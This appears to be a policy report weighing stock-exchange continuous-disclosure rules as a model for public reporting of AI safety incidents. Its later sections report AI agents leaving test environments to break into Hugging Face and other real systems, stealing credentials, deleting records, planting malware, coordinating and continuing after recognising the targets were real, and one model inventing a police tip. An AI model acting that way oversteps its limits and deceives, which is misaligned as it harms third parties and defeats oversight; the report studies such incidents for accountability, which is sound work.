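# Continuous disclosure rules for listed companies as a model for public reporting of serious AI safety incidents

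## How listed companies must report price-sensitive news

Continuous disclosure rules require a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange to publish price-sensitive information promptly, without waiting for its next periodic report. Annual and half-yearly accounts cover past performance, but the company must announce a profit warning, a takeover offer or a lost licence when it happens. Most major exchanges have some version of these rules, and in many countries breaking them carries legal penalties.

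The same duty might also be used to make serious AI safety incidents public. A company that trains advanced AI models may learn, well before outsiders do, that a model has caused grave harm or escaped its control during testing. If the company is listed, it already has a channel for urgent news and faces penalties for misusing it. But legislators and exchanges designed that channel for investors. How much safety news it could carry depends on what counts as price-sensitive, when a company is considered to know something, and what it may withhold. This section starts with Australia's rules, which are among the most detailed on these points, and then describes how the European, Hong Kong and American rules differ.

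### Why exchanges want news early

A share price reflects traders' estimates of what a company is worth, and those estimates are only as good as the information traders have. Suppose a company's mine floods and only the directors know. Anyone who buys shares before the news is published pays too much, and a director who sells in that time profits at the buyer's expense. Publishing the news ends both problems, and the sooner the company does it, the fewer people trade at the wrong price.

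Australian judges describe the purpose in much the same terms. *Continuous Disclosure* (2021), Guidance Note 8 from ASX, the operator of the main Australian exchange, quotes a 2010 New South Wales Court of Appeal ruling about the company James Hardie, which held that the regime exists to keep the market fully informed. The court added that timely news raises investors' confidence, makes managers more accountable and leaves less room for insider trading. ASX prefers the phrase "reasonably informed", because exceptions to the rule let companies lawfully keep some price-sensitive facts secret. The regime benefits people who trade shares, and it covers harm to anyone else only when that harm affects the share price.

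The ban on insider trading works alongside the duty to publish. Under section 1042D of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001), information is material for insider trading if it would be likely to influence people who commonly buy such investments in deciding whether to trade. The disclosure test uses almost the same words. ASX therefore suggests that officers who are unsure whether to announce something ask whether it would influence their own decision to buy or sell at the current price, and whether they would feel exposed to an insider-trading action if they traded. If the answer to either question is yes, the company may need to announce the information.

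### The Australian duty

The central provision is Listing Rule 3.1, in the *Continuous disclosure* chapter of ASX's rulebook (2021). A company must "immediately" tell ASX once it is aware of information about itself that, in the view of a reasonable person, would materially affect the price or value of its securities. ASX then releases the announcement to everyone at once. The Corporations Act gives the rule the force of law.

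ASX stresses that the information need not be financial or measurable in money, and that it can come from outside the company, although the rulebook's examples are mostly commercial: a mineral discovery, a big contract won or lost, a material lawsuit, or earnings well away from what the market expects. The information does have to concern the company in particular. A gold miner need not announce a drop in the gold price, since everyone can see that, but it must make an announcement if the drop means closing its mines.

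Under section 677 of the Act, information is material if it "would, or would be likely to, influence" people who commonly invest in securities when they decide whether to buy or sell the company's securities. The test is objective, so an honest belief that the news was unimportant is no defence. ASX excludes day traders from this class of investors because they deal on tiny price movements without regard to what a company is worth. It also interprets "influence" to mean that the news must be capable of moving an investor to act, not just of playing a minor role in the decision. In a 2016 case about the failed investment bank Babcock & Brown, the Full Federal Court accepted that the materiality of information about an uncertain event may depend on weighing the event's probability against its likely size, as in American law.

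Whether news is price-sensitive can depend on context. A small fall in earnings may be trivial for one company, but if the same fall puts another in breach of its loan terms, investors need to know. Disappointing drill results may matter little unless the company has already promoted good results nearby.

Because companies must predict how investors will react to news, ASX offers a rule of thumb, which it also uses to decide whether to refer a suspected breach to the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Generally, a price movement of 10 per cent or more, relative to the rest of the market, suggests that the news was material, and one of 5 per cent or less suggests that it was not. Whether the news behind a movement between the two was material depends on the circumstances. The Act contains no percentage, and a court is free to ignore ASX's figures.

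A company's duty to disclose information begins when it becomes aware of it. A company is aware of information as soon as one of its officers has obtained it, or ought reasonably to have obtained it, in the course of their duties. Officers include directors, the company secretary and senior managers who help make decisions about a substantial part of the business. ASX points out that without the words "ought reasonably", a company could delay its duty by not passing bad news to its officers.

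The courts have read the definition broadly. In May 2026 the Full Federal Court ruled against Worley, an engineering company whose shares had fallen 26 per cent in November 2013 when it cut its earnings forecast. *Shine Lawyers defeats Worley's High Court bid* (Neilson, 2026) quotes the court's three conditions for treating a company as having information that no officer actually had: the information existed, reasonable systems would have brought it to a relevant officer, and that officer, acting reasonably, would have seen its significance. The High Court refused Worley leave to appeal.

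In 2025 the same court recognised a limit, holding that Commonwealth Bank did not "have" certain facts merely because somebody could have worked them out by querying a database and doing calculations. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Continuous disclosure* considers this limit narrow. The law firm also doubts the main reason for the broad reading, which is that officers might otherwise avoid learning things. It argues that officers can hardly avoid a fact on purpose before they know it exists. That is a fair point about any single fact, but it is less persuasive about whole categories of news, since a manager can decline to set up a reporting line without knowing what would have been reported.

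Companies also often learn the facts gradually. If the first reports contain too little information for anyone to judge whether they matter, ASX accepts that the company may gather more, or take expert advice, before the time for disclosure starts to run. But the company must make those inquiries within a reasonable time, and it cannot claim to need more information just because delay is convenient.

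"Immediately" means promptly and without delay. ASX takes the phrase from a line of cases going back to an English judgment of 1879, and allows time to verify facts, draft carefully and obtain the board's approval where needed. News that arrives overnight can usually wait until just before trading opens. A company may not deliberately delay, however, even for an hour or so. In one case, ASIC alleged that a company knew by 3 pm that its bad loans had seriously worsened but did not publish the news until 7:14 pm. Trading had closed at about 4:10 pm, so investors traded without the news for little more than an hour, but the company had held it back to publish it with a share placement. A company that needs more time while the market is open can ask for a trading halt, a short stop to trading in its shares.

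An announcement must also be "accurate, complete and not misleading", and a recent High Court decision means that shareholders who sue over undisclosed information must describe it completely too. By April 2017 Commonwealth Bank knew that it had lodged 53,506 reports of large cash transactions late and had failed to monitor 778,370 accounts as money-laundering law required, but it did not tell the market. Its shares dropped substantially that August, when the financial-crime agency AUSTRAC announced proceedings, and shareholders brought two class actions. On 2 December 2026 the court unanimously found for the bank, as Australasian Lawyer's *High Court rules for Commonwealth Bank in shareholders' continuous disclosure class actions* (2026) reports. The shareholders had relied on the alarming facts and left out the mitigating ones: the late reports were at most 2.3 per cent of all such reports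 the bank filed, a single coding error had caused them, the bank had already fixed it, and AUSTRAC had not yet decided whether to act. Under the decision, a judge must decide whether the information was complete before considering how it would have affected the share price.

The case involved a failure in a company's systems rather than its accounts, which makes it unusually close to an event an AI developer might face. The ruling bars companies from publishing only the flattering facts and also bars claimants from suing over only the damning ones.

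### What a company may keep back

Some price-sensitive information can lawfully stay private for a time. Listing Rule 3.1A suspends the duty, but only while the company satisfies all three of its limbs. The first limb, rule 3.1A.1, requires at least one of five situations to apply:

- disclosing the information would breach a law;
- the information "concerns an incomplete proposal or negotiation";
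- it "comprises matters of supposition or is insufficiently definite to warrant disclosure";
- it is "generated for the internal management purposes" of the company;
- it is a trade secret.

The second condition, rule 3.1A.2, is that the information is confidential and ASX has not formed the view that it is no longer confidential. The third, rule 3.1A.3, is that a reasonable person would not expect the company to disclose the information. If any of the three conditions is not met, the company must publish the information immediately.

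ASX reads several of the five situations more narrowly than their wording might suggest. Disclosure counts as a breach of law only if it would breach a particular statute, regulation or order, so breaching a confidentiality agreement is not enough. A negotiation is complete once the company has committed itself, even by handshake, and the company cannot delay signing to delay the announcement. Information is insufficiently definite if it is so vague, doubtful or uncertain in its likelihood or impact that a reasonable person would not expect the company to publish it. A known event does not qualify just because nobody has worked out its cost yet, and the company should announce what it knows and promise to give the figure later.

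ASX applied the same thinking to data breaches in an example it added to its guidance, announced in May 2024 (ASX, 2024). HSF Kramer's *ASX's new continuous disclosure guidance on data breaches* (2024) reports that ASX acknowledges the facts early in an incident may be too uncertain to be material, or too indefinite to warrant disclosure.

The exception for internal management covers budgets, forecasts, board papers and professional advice. A company can keep a board paper private but must still disclose a price-sensitive event described in it. Trade secrets are also exempt. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that the company has tried to keep secret, which can include a formula, a program, a method or a client list. ASX explains that forcing a company to publish a secret so that investors can value its shares would destroy what gives the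 shares their value.

In the second limb, "confidential" means secret in fact. A company can tell its bankers, lawyers or a regulator without losing the exception, provided they keep the information secret. Whatever the company intended, a reasonably specific and accurate press report can end the exception, and so can a sudden, otherwise unexplained jump in the share price. The third limb rarely decides a case on its own. Under it, a company loses the exception if it publishes good results but withholds bad results of the same type, or if its silence would make another announcement misleading.

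Rule 3.1B overrides all the exceptions in rule 3.1A. If ASX believes that a company's shares are trading, or are about to trade, in a false market, it can demand any information needed to correct or prevent this, and the company must provide it immediately. In a false market, wrong or badly incomplete information interferes with proper pricing, for example because a false rumour is circulating or some traders know something that the rest do not. ASX can even require information that is not price-sensitive in itself, such as a denial that a rumoured deal exists.

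### Liability and the fault element

Until 2021 a company could face civil liability for failing to publish price-sensitive information it had, even if nobody proved that it was at fault. Parliament then confined the old provision, section 674, to criminal cases and created a new civil one, section 674A. A company is now liable for a civil penalty or damages only if it knew that the information would have a material effect on the price or value of its shares, or was reckless or negligent about whether it would. Parliament wanted to reduce the financial risk and insurance costs of companies and their officers. The duty to publish did not change (Colin Biggers & Paisley, *Permanent easing for listed companies continuous*). Keeves and Reichel (2021), two lawyers writing soon after the reform, thought that it should make little difference to how directors comply.

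It is still unclear how much protection the fault element gives. The first judgment to apply it came on 30 June 2026, in ASIC's case against the airline Regional Express (Rex). In February 2023 Rex had told the market it was optimistic about making an operating profit for the full year. By 14 April its chief executive was emailing the other directors about weakening domestic sales and "critically low" cash. Justice Black held that Rex no longer had reasonable grounds for its optimism by then and should have said so. He dealt with fault in one sentence, concluding from his other findings and the obvious importance of the matter to investors that Rex had been at least reckless.

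Johnson Winter Slattery sees two possible readings of the new section. On the first, a company is negligent about the price effect of facts simply because it failed to pass them up to its officers, so the fault element adds almost nothing. On the second, which the firm prefers, the company can be negligent about that effect only if somebody responsible for disclosure actually knew the facts. The Rex judgment tends to support the first reading, but it is weak authority because nobody really argued the point. The airline was in administration and sent no lawyers, and its chief executive had admitted breaching his own duties.

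### A profit downgrade, from first warning to announcement

The case of McPherson's, a listed consumer goods company, shows how the disclosure rules work together, mostly through the company's mistakes. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court finds consumer goods company hid China sales forecast collapse* (2026), the company told investors on 20 October 2020 to expect full-year profit to grow by 5 to 10 per cent. The forecast relied on about $48 million of skincare sales to its main Chinese distributor. Six days later the distributor sent a revised sales forecast of about $26 million, a cut of nearly half.

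At that point, a careful company would start checking the information against the rule. Its officers had the information, which concerned the company and undermined a number investors were relying on. But McPherson's argued in court that the revised forecast was still too indefinite to publish, because it was a draft, the distributor had yet to approve it, and the figure was open to negotiation. The court accepted that the company had treated the document as a draft.

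The argument no longer applied from 12 November, when the results of China's "11/11" online shopping event confirmed that sales had fallen short. The court held that these results and the draft together left the October guidance without a reasonable basis. Under the rule, the chief executive should then have taken both to the board and recommended an announcement. The company could have told the market that its guidance no longer held and that a new figure would follow, and it could have asked for a trading halt if it needed more time to word the announcement. Internal forecasts normally stay private, but an earlier decision about the retailer Myer prevents a company from using that as a reason to leave outdated guidance in place. Once a company has given public guidance, a reasonable person expects it to correct that guidance when earnings look likely to be materially lower.

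The board met on 17 November and nobody raised either matter. The company was raising money from investors at the time. It made an announcement on 1 December, 19 days after the sales results, and presented a 27 November meeting with the distributor as the first it had heard of the shortfall. The court found that McPherson's had breached its disclosure duty from 12 to 30 November and had misled the market by leaving its guidance in place, and that the former chief executive had breached his duty of care. He had also authorised the 1 December statement, and the judge observed that a statement can mislead even when it is literally true. The court left penalties for a later hearing.

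Such cases are common enough that in July 2025, ahead of the August results season, ASX (2025) reminded companies that it had been watching for market-sensitive earnings surprises over the previous few seasons.

### Britain, the European Union and Hong Kong

European law imposes a similar duty through its rules on insider dealing. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information must be precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the price significantly if published. The regulation defines information likely to have that effect as information a reasonable investor would probably use in deciding whether to trade. Britain kept this framework in its own law when it left the EU.

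The European test differs most from the Australian one on precision. Information about a future event is precise enough only if one can reasonably expect the event to happen. In a 2012 case about the departure of the chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, the EU's Court of Justice took this to mean a realistic prospect, and it refused to lower the bar for events that would have a larger effect. A remote chance of disaster may therefore fall outside the definition, however bad the disaster would be. The size of the effect matters only afterwards, when one considers what a reasonable investor would make of the news.

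European rules leave the decision to delay to the company, on its own responsibility, and have no list of exempt situations like the one in rule 3.1A. Under the original text, a company may delay if immediate publication would be likely to damage its legitimate interests, the delay is not likely to mislead the public, and it can keep the information confidential. Once it publishes, it must notify its regulator of the delay. A separate provision lets a bank in trouble delay to protect the financial system, if waiting is in the public interest and the regulator agrees beforehand. This is a rare case in which disclosure law takes account of the interests of people outside the market, and here those interests are a reason to delay publication.

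The EU loosened its version on 5 June 2026. In the Daimler case, the court had confirmed that an intermediate step, such as one stage of a merger negotiation, could itself be inside information, which a company then had to publish or justify delaying. Under the amended Article 17, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a protracted process, only the final event or circumstances, as soon as possible after they occur. Until then, companies must keep the steps confidential, or publish them if they cannot, and trading on them is still banned. The amendment also narrowed one of the conditions for delaying disclosure. Previously the delay could not mislead the public, and now the delayed information must not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same matter. Under the amendment's preamble, a company should still publish a one-off event, particularly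 one outside its control, as soon as it becomes aware of it. Britain has not copied the change, so a company listed in both London and Paris may have to publish an intermediate step or justify a delay under British rules, while EU rules allow it to wait.

Hong Kong made disclosure a statutory duty in 2013, under Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance. A listed company must disclose inside information to the public as soon as reasonably practicable after it comes to the company's knowledge. As in Australia, knowledge includes what an officer ought reasonably to have learned in doing their job, but the ordinance also requires that a reasonable person acting as an officer would consider the information to be inside information. Inside information must be specific, not generally known to the people likely to deal in the company's shares, and likely to affect the share price materially.

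Hong Kong has fewer safe harbours than Australia has exceptions. A company may stay silent if a local enactment or a court order forbids disclosure. Otherwise, it may stay silent only if it has taken reasonable precautions to keep the information confidential, the information has remained confidential, and the information concerns an incomplete proposal or negotiation, is a trade secret, concerns emergency funding from a central bank, or is covered by a waiver from the Securities and Futures Commission. No safe harbour covers internal management information or matters too indefinite to disclose, so a company with indefinite news has to argue that the news is not yet "specific". The Market Misconduct Tribunal can fine a company up to HK$8 million for a breach, and it can also fine directors.

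### The United States

American law, by contrast, imposes no general duty on a listed company to publish material news as it arises. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court remarked that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, unless there is a duty to disclose. It went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

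Instead of imposing a general duty to disclose, US rules list events that a company must report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Companies file the form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes it public. The events include signing or ending a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, bankruptcy, a large acquisition, a change of auditor, the departure of a director or top executive, and, since 2023, a material cybersecurity incident. A company may also use the form to announce anything else it thinks investors would want to know, but Form 8-K does not require it to report an unlisted event, however much that event would move the share price.

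The exchanges partly fill the gap. The New York Stock Exchange expects its companies to quickly release any news that might reasonably be expected to materially affect the market for their shares, and Nasdaq requires prompt disclosure of material information except in unusual circumstances. These rules are close to Listing Rule 3.1 in wording but much weaker in practice, because the United States has no equivalent of section 674A to back them. The exchanges enforce their own rules, and American courts have generally not let shareholders sue over breaches.

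Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", restricts selective disclosure, which is giving price-sensitive information to some outsiders before the whole market has it. The SEC adopted it in 2000, after complaints that companies were briefing favoured analysts first. If a company deliberately tells material news to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the news promptly, generally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading begins, whichever is later. The rule does not apply to disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, and it does not require a company to publish news that it has not selectively disclosed.

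All of these rules depend on the meaning of "material", which the Supreme Court settled in two cases. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned facts omitted from a document asking shareholders to vote on a takeover. The court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to treat it as important when choosing how to vote. Put another way, a reasonable investor would have to see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. A lower court had counted any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. The justices thought this test was too broad, because companies afraid of being sued would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

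*Basic* dealt with events that may never happen. The company, Basic, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price of the eventual offer. Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The court rejected any such fixed cutoff. It adopted the *TSC* test for Rule 10b-5 and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will occur against its anticipated magnitude for the company as a whole. The formula came from a 1968 appeal court decision about insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, who had bought shares because of one very promising drill hole.

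A rough way to weigh uncertain news is to multiply the chance of the event by the share of the company's value at stake. A one-in-ten chance of losing 40 per cent comes to 4 per cent, while a four-in-five chance of losing 2 per cent comes to 1.6 per cent, so the less likely event can be the more material one. The Supreme Court set no threshold for the result and left the weighing to the facts of each case. Materiality alone does not oblige a company to publish a fact, but the company may not lie about a material fact or omit it from a statement that would be misleading without it.

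If McPherson's had been an American company, no item on Form 8-K would have required it to report the collapse of its sales forecast. The exchange would have expected a prompt announcement, and repeating the October guidance or selling new shares on the strength of it would have exposed the company to a fraud claim. But a company that had given no guidance and was selling no shares could probably have said nothing until its next quarterly report without breaching federal securities law.

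## AI developers on the stock market and recent failures of their models

Most large listed AI developers trade in the United States, where companies have no general duty to publish price-sensitive news. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them on 19 November 2026 when it listed on Nasdaq. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and Scripps News (2026) reported that it began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price but had lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon.

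The previous record belonged to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June. SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so a disclosure duty on listed companies would cover xAI's models through SpaceX. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also train advanced models, and their shares have traded on Nasdaq for years.

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Larger Chinese groups that also build models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were already listed there. Hong Kong's statutory disclosure duty covers all of them, so on paper they have a broader duty to publish than their American rivals.

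OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the most important unlisted developer. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company had not decided when to list and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but is not its parent, so it would have to announce an OpenAI incident only if the incident mattered to Microsoft's own investors.

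OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during the incidents described below. Anthropic listed about six weeks after the latest of its reports on them, and its prospectus was subject to separate disclosure rules. No stock exchange rule required either company to announce anything, so the incidents show what developers publish when the choice is largely theirs. The companies' own accounts also give fairly exact dates for what happened and who knew when.

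| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Claude models reach three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | 30 July |
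| Claude model reaches other outside systems | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Claude model sends a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, and that autonomous AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users what the intruder had reached and advised them to replace their access tokens. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on.

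Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills internally, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Although nobody had instructed them to attack another company, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

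Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had published its own announcement.

Signs had appeared inside OpenAI much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through a channel it was not supposed to use, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling that response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

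The agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation found that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the breach, and a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

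The breach revealed a danger much greater than the damage it caused. Agents that were meant to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some recognised that they were attacking a third party without permission and carried on, although others refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that its current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

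The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In later tests, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these evaluations. These findings are fairly reassuring about the product that customers use, but much less so about internal testing, where OpenAI had applied neither protection.

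OpenAI published its account in stages. The July announcement gave preliminary findings, and by 24 July *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) was reporting growing calls for more. Hugging Face then released a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI added a seven-point update to its original post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, published their own investigation.

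In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked two questions that the first announcement had left open, namely how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether similar incidents should have warned it beforehand. They also wrote that state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach at all. The August report showed that detection took eight days and that warning signs went back to May. The 21 July announcement had correctly credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, but it did not mention that another team had seen signs of trouble about eight weeks earlier. Anyone judging the company's controls would have wanted to know that, and the public had to wait another five weeks to find out. After the August publications, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue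 AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

### Claude models in misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It began on 23 July, and when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

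Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Claude attacked real systems as a result. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

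The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

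At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been told nothing was real and seemed to believe it. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had re-run the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that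 justified continuing, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It now described the behaviour as misalignment, more severe than any it had previously reported in the documents it publishes with its models. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed. It attributed the limits of its first analysis partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete report but a weaker one for overconfident claims, because the company could have published the same facts just as quickly without claiming to know the cause.

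The first search had also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

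The danger extended beyond the models involved in these incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. They took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are running.

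The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also discovered such behaviour. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The public learned of the incident from this report rather than from the developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

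Rep. Casar's office also questioned how complete Anthropic's disclosures were. In a letter, it called the company's 24 August reply to earlier questions "insufficient". The reply had not addressed how often in the past year Anthropic's internally used models had acted outside their authorised limits, or whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. Anthropic's September search partly answered these questions, but it covered only cases about as serious as the four already known.

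### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

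In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or making purchases, but not submitting forms. On the night of 18 July it filled in a form on the police department's unsolved murders website, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description.

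The tip did no known harm to the investigation, because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody forwarded it to homicide detectives. But a model doing routine work had invented evidence in a murder case, and neither its instructions nor Anthropic's monitoring had prevented it. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on it or looked for someone who did not exist.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the same notification date. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to notify the police. After identifying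 the July break-ins, it contacted the affected organisations within three days.

Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved, because the company wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and they had asked not to be named. The police department issued its own statement. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

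Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to publicise such a small failure six weeks before its stock market debut. It presented the report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour, between the longer documents it already releases. In September it had promised clear criteria for what it would report and when. Such criteria would make its disclosures more predictable, but Anthropic would still set the criteria itself.

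### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI twice stopped work on advanced models in the months after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the security of its research systems, have people try to break into them, and move staff to safety work.

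The August pause was a response to harm that had already happened and to the expected abilities of OpenAI's next models. The pause harmed nobody outside the company, but OpenAI acknowledged that its wider safety work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. All of this was public within weeks, but OpenAI did not say how much the delays would cost or which products they might affect.

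The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. A model had again got past limits on its internet access, less than a month after OpenAI described its new controls.

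## The view that existing securities law is enough

If OpenAI had been a listed company when its models broke into Hugging Face, American securities law would have governed much of what it told investors about the breach. The SEC and many corporate lawyers think this law needs no special rules for AI, because the test of financial materiality applies to any subject. A safety failure that threatens a company's revenue, provokes new regulation or drives away customers matters to investors just as a factory fire or a failed drug trial does. On this view, companies must already address serious enough model failures in their reports.

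### The SEC's position

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the commission, voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. Under the proposal, companies would define what they mean by AI, say how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects it has on their operations and customers. The committee thought existing disclosures were too inconsistent for investors to compare. The proposal was aimed at companies in any industry that use AI, and none of its three points dealt with safety incidents.

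The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, opposed even this modest step. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that investors could rely on the existing rules and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that a question about board oversight could push companies into setting up oversight bodies they did not need, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025).

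Atkins repeated the argument in March 2026. He said in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (Atkins, 2026) that the reasonable-shareholder test should decide how companies disclose AI developments, as it does for any other development. In July, he added in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (Atkins, 2026) that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate their financial returns. He rejected "double materiality", under which companies would also report their effects on the outside world. He was also sympathetic to an idea from several large law firms, which would let companies omit immaterial information even where Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rulebook for the content of filings, requires it. If the SEC adopted this idea, an AI requirement in Regulation S-K would add little to the general test.

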